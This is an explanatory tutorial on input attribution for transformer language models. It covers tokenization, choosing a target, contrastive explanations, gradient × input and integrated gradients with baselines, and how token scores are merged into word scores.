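# Input attribution in transformer language models: scoring tokens and merging the scores into word importance

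## Tokens, words and what an attribution score says

Input attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input mattered. For a language model, both the input and the output are text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result of such a method as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) mentions two uses. An engineer with a faulty summary needs to know whether an invented fact traces back to the source document or to the model's own earlier text, and a safety researcher wants to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer.

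Much of the work on these methods concerned classifiers, which take in a text and pick one label from a short list. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues observed in *Inseq* (2023), the paper behind a software library of that name, that attribution for a classifier takes a single step and yields one score per unit of input. A model that generates text makes a new prediction for every unit it writes, so a single reply comes with a table of scores. These units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, so anyone who wants to know which words mattered has to merge the token scores into word scores.

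### How text becomes tokens

A neural network computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. A vocabulary of whole words cannot include every word, and those of neural translation systems in 2015 typically held 30,000 to 50,000. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) looked at 100 rare words from their German training data and found that 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A translator can often translate such words from their parts without having seen them before.

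Sennrich and colleagues adapted byte pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994, to split words into tokens. The procedure starts with single characters as symbols. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for as many merges as the designer chooses. Sennrich and colleagues illustrate it with a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The merges join "l" to "o", then "lo" to "w", and also "e" to a final "r". The same merges turn "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er". Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces.

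BPE is still the de facto standard for large language models, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). Schaeffer and Koyejo explain in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) that most current open models use either a version that starts from the 256 possible byte values or a tokenizer that falls back on bytes, so any string can be encoded. Vocabularies have also grown, from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. OpenAI went to roughly 200,000 with GPT-4o in 2024, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), and *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) lists the same tokenizer for the GPT-5 family. A larger vocabulary leaves more words whole, but some words are always split.

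Because the merges follow frequency, the pieces need not mean anything. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. Some recent tokenizers also merge across word boundaries, so that one token covers several words. That token's score belongs to the whole phrase, and no rule for merging scores can recover separate scores for the words inside it.

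Suppose a model continues the prompt "The waiter was unhelpful and" with "rude". Its tokenizer splits "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful" and leaves the other words whole. The prompt then has five words but seven tokens, and an attribution method returns seven scores. Three of these are for parts of "unhelpful", so there is no single score for how much that word mattered.

Some evidence suggests that language models, like readers, process words as units. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models assemble a representation of the whole word at the position of its last token. *Token Erasure* found that in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, information about the individual tokens fades at that position within the early layers. However, *DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method, notes that scores may be spread over the pieces of a word and still be informative, since a high score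 on one piece can indicate what triggered the model's memory of the full word. Token scores are therefore worth keeping even when the aim is a score per word.

### How the model produces the next token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in decoder-only transformers, which include GPT and Llama models. Each token's number selects one row of a large table, and that row, a vector of $d$ numbers, is the token's embedding. The prompt about the waiter becomes seven such vectors, which pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position. Attention blocks bring in information from the current and earlier positions only, and feed-forward blocks transform each position separately.

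After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, which gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Where $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary,

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(\ell_w)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\ell_v)}.$$

In a vocabulary of only three tokens, invented logits of 6 for "rude", 5 for "slow" and 2 for "kind" give probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others.

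The system then selects a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. The probability of a reply $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product with one factor per step:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \cdot P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

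The context at a step is everything the model conditions on, which is the prompt and the tokens generated so far. Nguyen stresses that each generated token is an output at one step and an input at every later step. If the model generates a full stop after "rude", then "rude" may have influenced the full stop. The scores for a reply form an attribution matrix, with one row per input token and one column per generated token. In the example, the column for "rude" has seven entries and the column for the full stop has eight.

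### What a score measures

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target, which the analyst computes from the model's output, such as the logit of "rude". A token's attribution score is the method's estimate of how much that token contributed to the target. A signed score is positive if the token raised the target and negative if it lowered it, while an unsigned score gives only the size of the influence. The following scores for "rude" are invented.

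| Input token | Signed score | Unsigned score |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| waiter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| un | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| help | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| ful | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The token "help" ranks last by signed score, because it is the only one that counts against "rude", but second by unsigned score, ahead of "waiter". Both rankings are correct, so a chart that does not state which kind of score it shows is easy to misread. Some methods can give only unsigned scores because they take the length of a vector. In other cases the analyst removes the sign afterwards, partly to keep positive and negative scores from cancelling.

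Negative scores are common in practice. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) applied a gradient method to 25,650 responses and found that about half of the 2.44 million scored tokens had negative scores. The study interprets a negative score as a push against the predicted answer. Yet the tokens with the largest negative values were overwhelmingly punctuation marks, formatting and function words such as "the" and "of", and it is hard to see how a comma could be evidence against an answer. It is probably safer to read the sign as a result of the arithmetic than as a claim about meaning. Methods that remove tokens also produce negative scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces each token in turn with a padding token and records the effect on the model's confidence in its answer. It then divides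 every score by the sum of the absolute values, which makes the sizes comparable between methods and keeps the signs.

A token's contribution is always measured relative to another version of the input. If "un" added 1.4 to the logit, it did so compared with an input in which "un" was absent, and there is no neutral way to build that input. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's survey is that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a score has meaning only relative to them. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis, which measures how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods do not measure that unless further assumptions hold, and studies rarely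 state those assumptions.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of attribution. Input attribution, which the paper calls feature attribution, scores the parts of the text that the model receives when someone uses it. Training data attribution scores the examples from which the model learned. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as single neurons or attention heads.

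Methods for scoring the input fall into a few families. Gradient methods use the derivative of the target with respect to each token's embedding, which measures how fast the target changes when the embedding changes slightly. Perturbation methods remove, mask or replace parts of the input and measure how the target changes. Attention methods start from the weights that the model's attention blocks use to mix information between positions. Decomposition methods split the model's computation into a sum of terms and assign each term to an input token.

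### Faithfulness and plausibility

Scores from any method can be good in two senses, faithfulness and plausibility, which people easily confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Input scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what the output depends on. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the scores with passages that people have highlighted, or by asking people directly, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes.

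A chart that puts most of the weight on "unhelpful" can be plausible but unfaithful. Almost any English speaker would find it convincing, but if the model is about as likely to write "rude" after "The waiter was helpful and", then "unhelpful" made little difference to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

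They argue that human judgement therefore has no place in a test of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's computation.

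Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that heat maps over text rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and a split word shows why one might doubt it. The effect of "help" on "rude" depends heavily on whether "un" comes before it, so giving each piece a separate score is a simplification. They conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation approximates the model and loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

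### The steps and their decisions

Most attribution methods don't produce a single score for each word. Their raw scores must first be condensed, a step called aggregation, which Sarti and colleagues describe as fundamental but often overlooked. In their example, the word "Explanation" is split into "Expl" and "anation", and each piece receives one score for each dimension of its embedding. Getting from a generated text to word scores takes six steps.

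1. Choose the output to explain. The analyst decides which generated token or tokens are of interest, which number serves as the target, and whether earlier generated tokens may receive scores alongside the prompt.
2. Compute the scores. This requires a method and its settings, above all the baseline, the reference input that stands for "this information is absent".
3. Reduce the numbers for each token to one. Gradient methods give a number for every dimension of the embedding, and the analyst has to decide whether the single score keeps a sign.
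4. Merge the tokens of each word. Someone has to settle what counts as a word, for instance with hyphens and punctuation, and whether the word receives the sum of its token scores, their average or something else. Sarti and colleagues' example merges the pieces before it reduces the embedding numbers, so the order is a choice too.
5. Combine the scores over several output tokens, if the explanation concerns more than one. The decision is which columns of the attribution matrix to include and how much weight each should have.
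6. Test the result. The analyst picks a test of faithfulness that changes the input and checks the effect on the same target that the scores claim to explain.

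## Choosing the output to explain for each generated token

Attribution works on one generated token at a time. For each token $y_t$, the analyst chooses a target $f_t$, and the method scores how much each token in the prompt $x$ and the earlier output $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ contributes to $f_t$. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a classification with the vocabulary as the labels. Any attribution method developed for classifiers can therefore score the tokens at a single step.

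### Filling the attribution matrix

The scores for $y_t$ fill column $t$ of the attribution matrix. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, that column has $n + t - 1$ entries, because the $t - 1$ tokens generated earlier also count as input. A reply of $T$ tokens needs $nT + T(T-1)/2$ scores in total. Here are the first two columns for the prompt about the waiter, again with invented numbers.

| Scored token | Column for "rude" | Column for "." |
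|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| waiter | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| un | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| help | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| ful | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| and | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| rude | (none) | 1.1 |

The cell for "rude" in its own column is empty because the model had not yet read "rude" when it generated it. In the next column, "rude" has the highest score, which makes sense because the sentence could not stop at "and".

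*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same shift in a longer reply. The model continues "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box". The score of "innovate" is 0.7 for "think" and then falls to 0.45, 0.2 and 0.15 for the next three tokens, while the probability of the generated token rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The prompt led the model to start the idiom, and the model then completed it based largely on the idiom's earlier words.

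Scoring only the prompt misses the influence of earlier generated tokens on later ones. In an example by Sarti and colleagues, a model answers "yes" to the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" and then produces an end-of-text token. It can stop because it has already generated "yes", which scores for the question alone would not show. Sarti and colleagues recommend scoring the generated tokens too in most cases, though scores for the source text alone are useful for finding which source word a translated word corresponds to.

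The opposite mistake is to read a low score for the prompt as proof that the prompt did not matter. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. When a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir.", the words "Le chien est" help to predict that an adjective comes next, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Nguyen measured how the scores divide on 120 factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The generated tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions) 10%, and the tokens that mark up the chat format 36%. These shares come from one method and one model, and would probably differ for long answers.

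To score only the prompt tokens, the analyst can hold the generated tokens fixed, so that they stay in the context at their actual values but receive no score. This can give different prompt scores from scoring every token and deleting the generated tokens' rows afterwards. Nguyen used integrated gradients, a method that compares the input with a baseline, and holding tokens fixed changes that baseline. The ranking of the prompt tokens then had a correlation of only 0.63 with the original ranking, and almost half of the top five tokens changed. Even these scores leave out some of the prompt's influence. "Innovate" also affected "box" indirectly by making "think" likely, but the scores for "box" are computed with "think" already in the context and don't include that effect.

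### Explaining a text that already exists

When the text to explain comes from a log, another model or a person, the analyst can use forced decoding. At each step, the analyst feeds the model the prompt and the supplied text so far, and takes as the target the logit or probability of the next supplied token, whether or not the model would have chosen it. Because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, one run over the full text gives the logits for every step, but the attribution method still has to score each step separately. If a log contains the original tokens, the analyst should use them, since the same string can often be split in several ways.

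Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, use this approach to look for stereotypes. Their prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and ends with "His personal interests include". They supply the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." and score parts of the prompt. The name "Dave" scores 0.47 for golf and −0.45 for cooking, and "His" also scores positive for golf and negative for cooking. Supplying the list means the analyst doesn't have to wait for the model to generate it, which could take a long time.

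However, the model may never have written the supplied text. Sarti and colleagues warn that forced decoding has limitations when the text differs greatly from the model's natural output. If "rude" has a probability of one in a million, its scores show what raises or lowers that small probability, but they don't explain the model's own output. Later steps have a further problem because they condition on text the model would have been unlikely to produce. It helps to print each supplied token's probability beside its column, which the Inseq library can do, and to be wary of columns where the probability is very low.

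### Logit, probability and log-probability

According to Ferrando and colleagues, analysts commonly use the logit or the probability of the generated token as the target. These two targets can give considerably different attribution scores. The table lists them and the other main options for a token $w$, with $o$ as an alternative token.

| Target | Formula | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
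| Logit | $\ell_w$ | the raw number for $w$, regardless of other tokens |
| Probability | $P(w)$ | how likely $w$ was |
| Log-probability | $\log P(w)$ | how likely $w$ was, on a scale of ratios |
| Log-odds | $\log \frac{P(w)}{1-P(w)}$ | $w$ against all other tokens together |
| Entropy | $-\sum_v P(v) \log P(v)$ | how unsure the model was |
| Logit difference | $\ell_w - \ell_o$ | $w$ against one alternative |

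The softmax formula shows why a logit alone can mislead. Taking its logarithm gives

$$\log P(w) = \ell_w - \log \sum_{v \in V} \exp(\ell_v).$$

The second term depends on every logit in the vocabulary. For a small change in the input, which changes each logit $\ell_v$ by $d\ell_v$, the targets change by

$$d \log P(w) = d\ell_w - \sum_{v \in V} P(v)\, d\ell_v, \qquad dP(w) = P(w)\, d\log P(w).$$

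A token therefore becomes more probable only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average rise across all the logits. For example, in a three-token vocabulary, "rude", "slow" and "kind" might have logits of 6, 5 and 2. If adding a sentence about a long wait raises "rude" to 7 and "slow" to 8, the logit of "rude" goes up by 1 but its probability drops from 0.72 to 0.27. The new sentence then counts in favour of "rude" if the target is the logit, but against it if the target is the probability.

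Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this into a general objection. Adding the same function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged for every input, but it can change the gradients of the logits, which many methods use as scores, to anything. They conclude that logits are meaningless on their own. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the problem on an image classifier. The altered classifier gave the same probabilities and probability-based heat maps as before, but its logit-based heat maps were badly distorted.

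That was deliberate tampering, and ordinary training does not seem to produce such extreme cases. Srinivas and Fleuret found it puzzling that logit gradients usually look sensible. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that swap a model's internal values between two runs, calls the plain logit somewhat unprincipled but notes that it tends to work in practice.

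Probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they barely move when the model is nearly certain. If only the token's own logit changes, the probability changes at the rate $P(w)(1 - P(w))$ and the log-probability at the rate $1 - P(w)$. At a probability of 0.5 these rates are 0.25 and 0.5, but at 0.99 both are about 0.01. An input token can then have a tiny score even though it raised the logit a lot. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama 2, gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability grows by only 0.01, while the log-odds, the measure the study prefers, go from about 4.6 to 13.8. Log-odds avoid both problems because they don't flatten near certainty and don't change when a constant is added to all logits.

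The choice of target also affects which input tokens rank highest. With everything else unchanged, Nguyen found rank correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. For a gradient taken at the actual input, log-probability and probability rank the tokens identically, because $dP(w)$ is $d\log P(w)$ multiplied by $P(w)$, the same factor for every input token. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because it averages gradients over many points between the baseline and the input, and $P(w)$ differs from point to point. Reports of such scores therefore need to state the target as well as the method.

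### Entropy and the whole distribution

Entropy can be the target when the question is not about a particular token. The scores then indicate which parts of the input made the model more or less sure, but not what it was sure of. In the three-token example, the entropy is about 0.64, and swapping the logits of "rude" and "slow" would change the most likely word but not the entropy. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) offers three targets for the same gradient method: the logit of a chosen token, the full predicted distribution, and the model's confidence.

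Comparing whole distributions can also help decide which generated tokens to explain. Sarti and colleagues describe PECoRe, which runs the model with and without the supporting context and measures how much the predicted distribution changes at each step. It then attributes only the tokens that depend on the context. In their demonstration, a model answered a question using Wikipedia passages, but the passages had little influence on the answer itself. Sarti and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised the answer, and it answered correctly when they removed the passages.

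### Contrasting the chosen token with an alternative

To generate a word, a model has to select a grammatical form that fits, a meaning that fits, and one word among near-synonyms. Attribution scores for one generated token mix the evidence for all three choices. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) proposed asking why the model predicted one token instead of another token, called the foil.

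Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution gives the highest score to "from", the last word of the prompt. "From" matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would matter just as much for "crying" or "walking". When they contrast "barking" with "crying", "dog" stands out, and when they contrast it with "walking", "stop" does, because people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

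For a gradient method, the contrast requires one change to the target. Where $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$, $y_t$ is the predicted token, $y_f$ is the foil and $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, the contrastive gradient is

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big).$$

The simplest score is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. It measures how strongly a change to token $i$ could shift the model's output toward one of the two words over the other.

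The next table contrasts "rude" with "friendly" in the running example. The scores for "rude" are the same as before, and the scores for "friendly" are also invented.

| Input token | Score for "rude" | Score for "friendly" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| waiter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| was | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| un | 1.4 | −1.2 | 2.6 |
| help | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| ful | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
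| and | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Waiter" has the second-highest score for the plain logit of "rude". It raises the logit of "friendly" by the same amount, presumably because both words describe how waiters treat people, so its contrastive score is zero. In the contrastive scores, almost all of the preference for "rude" comes from "un", while "help" favors "friendly".

Subtracting finished scores like this works only if they are signed and the method is linear in its target. With unsigned scores, the subtraction has to happen before the scores are computed. If a token's gradients for the two words have the same length but point in opposite directions, subtracting their lengths gives zero, even though the token strongly affects the choice between the words.

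A logit difference also avoids the problems of the simpler targets. Anything added equally to all logits cancels, and since $\ell_w - \ell_o = \log \frac{P(w)}{P(o)}$, the difference does not flatten out as $P(w)$ approaches 1. But the difference ignores every token except these two. In the example with the long wait, the difference between "rude" and "kind" grew from 4 to 5 even though "rude" lost most of its probability to "slow". The result also depends on the foil. A contrast between "rude" and "impolite" would be about word choice and have little to do with the waiter's behaviour.

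Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 kinds of sentence pair, with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally picked out the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. These results are good evidence that the contrast separates grammar from other influences, but the test assumes that the models rely on the word a grammarian would point to, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

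In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrasts to the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on standard benchmarks. They looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong and for an alternative that would have led to a correct answer. They required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. In one case, the user had forbidden commas but the model wrote one. The contrast between the comma and "and" showed that the word "commas" in the instruction did not lower the comma's logit relative to that of "and" in the smallest model, but clearly did in a larger one.

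Tan and colleagues judged that the input scores alone revealed the problem in most of the usable cases on three of the four benchmarks. On mathematics, many errors remained unexplained, such as a wrong digit in the value of a power. Only 17% to 41% of the failures were usable, depending on the benchmark, partly because the alternative token had to lead the model to a correct answer. The approach is poorly suited to mistakes that build up over several steps, since there may be no single token at which the answer went wrong.

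## Scores from gradients

Once the analyst has chosen a target, one way to score the input is to see how the target changes when the input changes slightly. Derivatives measure this, and the software that trains neural networks already computes them. The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients all start from these derivatives.

### The gradient at a token's embedding

A token's number in the vocabulary is a whole number, so it can't change by the arbitrarily small amounts a gradient requires, and tokens with adjacent numbers may have nothing in common. As Miglani and colleagues point out, looking up an embedding is typically not differentiable, so gradient methods work with the embedding itself, whose entries can take any value.

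Let $x_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$, with entries $x_{i,1}, \dots, x_{i,d}$, and let $f(x)$ be the target for the whole sequence of embeddings $x$. The gradient for token $i$ is the vector

$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,d}}\right).$$

Each entry of a token's gradient measures how fast the target would change if the corresponding entry of the token's embedding increased and everything else stayed the same. The gradient therefore has as many entries as the embedding, which is 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B. For a single target, the seven tokens of the waiter prompt have 14,336 gradient entries in total.

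The computation takes two passes. The forward pass runs the model and produces the target. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the target back through the layers to the embeddings, which gives the derivatives for every input token at once.

The analyst usually reduces each vector to an unsigned score by taking its length. This score measures sensitivity, or how much the target would change if the embedding moved slightly in the most effective direction. It doesn't measure how much the token contributed, because the model might be very sensitive to changes in a word that currently contributes nothing.

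### Gradient × input

To estimate a contribution, the analyst can use the gradient to predict what would happen without the token. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the embeddings, the first-order approximation is

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot \delta_i.$$

Setting $\delta_i = -x_i$ for one token turns its embedding into the zero vector. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input after that change, then

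$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\, x_{i,j}.$$

The right-hand side is gradient × input. As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two entries. If "un" has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.6, −0.2), its score is 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.4. If "help" has the embedding (1, 2) and the gradient (0.2, −0.4), its score is 1 × 0.2 + 2 × (−0.4) = −0.6. Unlike the length of a gradient, these scores can be negative.

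Gradient × input assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero. This is true of a linear model, so the approximation is exact and the score is a coefficient times the value of its input. A transformer is far from linear, and replacing a whole embedding with zeros is not a small change, so the slope may change along the way.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

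A function with two inputs shows how this assumption can fail:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2).$$

The inputs could represent evidence from two words, either of which would be enough to settle the prediction. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, so the function returns 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1 and the result at 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both inputs, and so is gradient × input, even though the inputs raised the result from 0 at (0, 0) to 1. This problem is called saturation, where the function responds to changes at lower input values but is flat around the actual input.

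The same thing can happen in a language model. The probability of a token flattens as it approaches 1. Using the logit as the target avoids that cause, but functions inside the network can level off too.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts at a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For entry $j$ of token $i$, the score is

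$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}(x) = (x_{i,j} - x'_{i,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}\, d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ gives the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All tokens move together, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ every embedding is halfway between its baseline and its actual value.

Take (0, 0) as the baseline in the example. The line to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the function equals $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. Up to $\alpha = 0.5$ the sum of the inputs is below 1, and the derivative with respect to each input is 1. Beyond $\alpha = 0.5$ both derivatives are 0. The average derivative is therefore 0.5, and since each input moved from 0 to 1,

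$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0) \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (1 - 0) \times 0.5 = 0.5.$$

The two scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much the function rose between the baseline and the input.

### What completeness guarantees

This agreement is an instance of completeness, which holds for integrated gradients in general. As $\alpha$ increases, the chain rule gives the rate at which the target changes:

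$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i,j} - x'_{i,j})\, \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side gives the sum of all the scores, so

$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{IG}_{i,j}(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the logit of "rude" is 6 for the waiter prompt and 1 at the baseline, the scores of the seven tokens add up to 5. The remaining 1 is the logit at the baseline, which is not attributed to any token.

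Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the tokens. In the example, a path could first raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raise $x_2$. The function reaches 1 during the first part, so $x_1$ would receive a score of 1 and $x_2$ would receive 0. These scores also add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line with a symmetry argument. If swapping two inputs never changes the function, and the inputs have equal values at both the baseline and the actual point, they should receive equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

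Sundararajan and colleagues relied on such requirements, which they call axioms, because they could not find an experiment that distinguished flaws in the method from flaws in the model or side effects of altering the input. The axioms still leave room for disagreement. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the full value of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller input. Changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input 0.5. They concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

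Integrated gradients also satisfies the linearity axiom, so an analyst can get contrastive scores by subtracting the signed scores for "friendly" from those for "rude", provided both use the same baseline and path.

### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black picture as the baseline for images. Text has no such obvious baseline, and the usual choices rest on different assumptions.

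| Baseline for each token | What it assumes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | an embedding of zeros carries no information | it is not the embedding of a real token |
| Padding token | the model treats filler as absence | the model may never have learned from this embedding |
| Mask or unknown-word token | the model treats the token as a hidden or unfamiliar word | many decoder models have no trained mask token |
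| Average embedding | a typical token is neutral | the average need not resemble any token or be neutral for the target |
| Another real word | the comparison of interest is with that word | the result depends on the word |

Sundararajan and colleagues found that the zero vector worked well in text models. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so the zero vector represents a completely unimportant word, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid input. They also tested a model that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The scores linked "how many" to numeric answers, as expected, but also showed that the name "charles" wrongly pushed the model toward predicting a yes/no question.

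They also recommend checking that the prediction at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output. This advice suits probabilities better than logits, since a logit of zero has no special meaning. A low value isn't enough to make a baseline suitable, because if someone tampered with an input until its score for a given answer reached zero, the attributions would partly reflect the tampering. For a language model, it makes sense to check whether the token probabilities at the baseline already favour the chosen word.

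Using a real word as the baseline gives the clearest comparison. Miglani and colleagues advise replacing a city with another city when removing or replacing parts of a prompt, so that the text remains natural, and the same idea works for baselines. If the baseline replaces "waiter" with "chef" and keeps every other token, the score for "waiter" shows what that word added compared with "chef". The other tokens all score zero because they are the same in the input and the baseline. The baseline must have as many tokens as the input, which is awkward when the replacement word splits into a different number of tokens.

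An experiment with BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, shows how much the baseline can matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial tokens in the training data of text classifiers so that the tokens determined the label, then checked whether attribution methods ranked them highest. On short film reviews with a single planted token, integrated gradients of the logit ranked it highest in 29% of cases with a zero baseline, 71% with the mask token and 79% with padding. On longer reviews the figures were 59%, 99% and 28%, in the same order. Padding was the best baseline on the short reviews and the worst on the longer ones, so a baseline that works on one dataset may fail on another.

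### The number of steps and the completeness gap

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point on the line, so it uses a finite sum with $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{i,j}(x) \approx (x_{i,j} - x'_{i,j}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,j}}.$$

With one step, the sum is the gradient at the input times the input's difference from the baseline. If the baseline is zero, this is gradient × input. More steps bring the sum closer to the integral, as the example $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ shows.

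| Steps $m$ | Score for each input | Sum of scores | Gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

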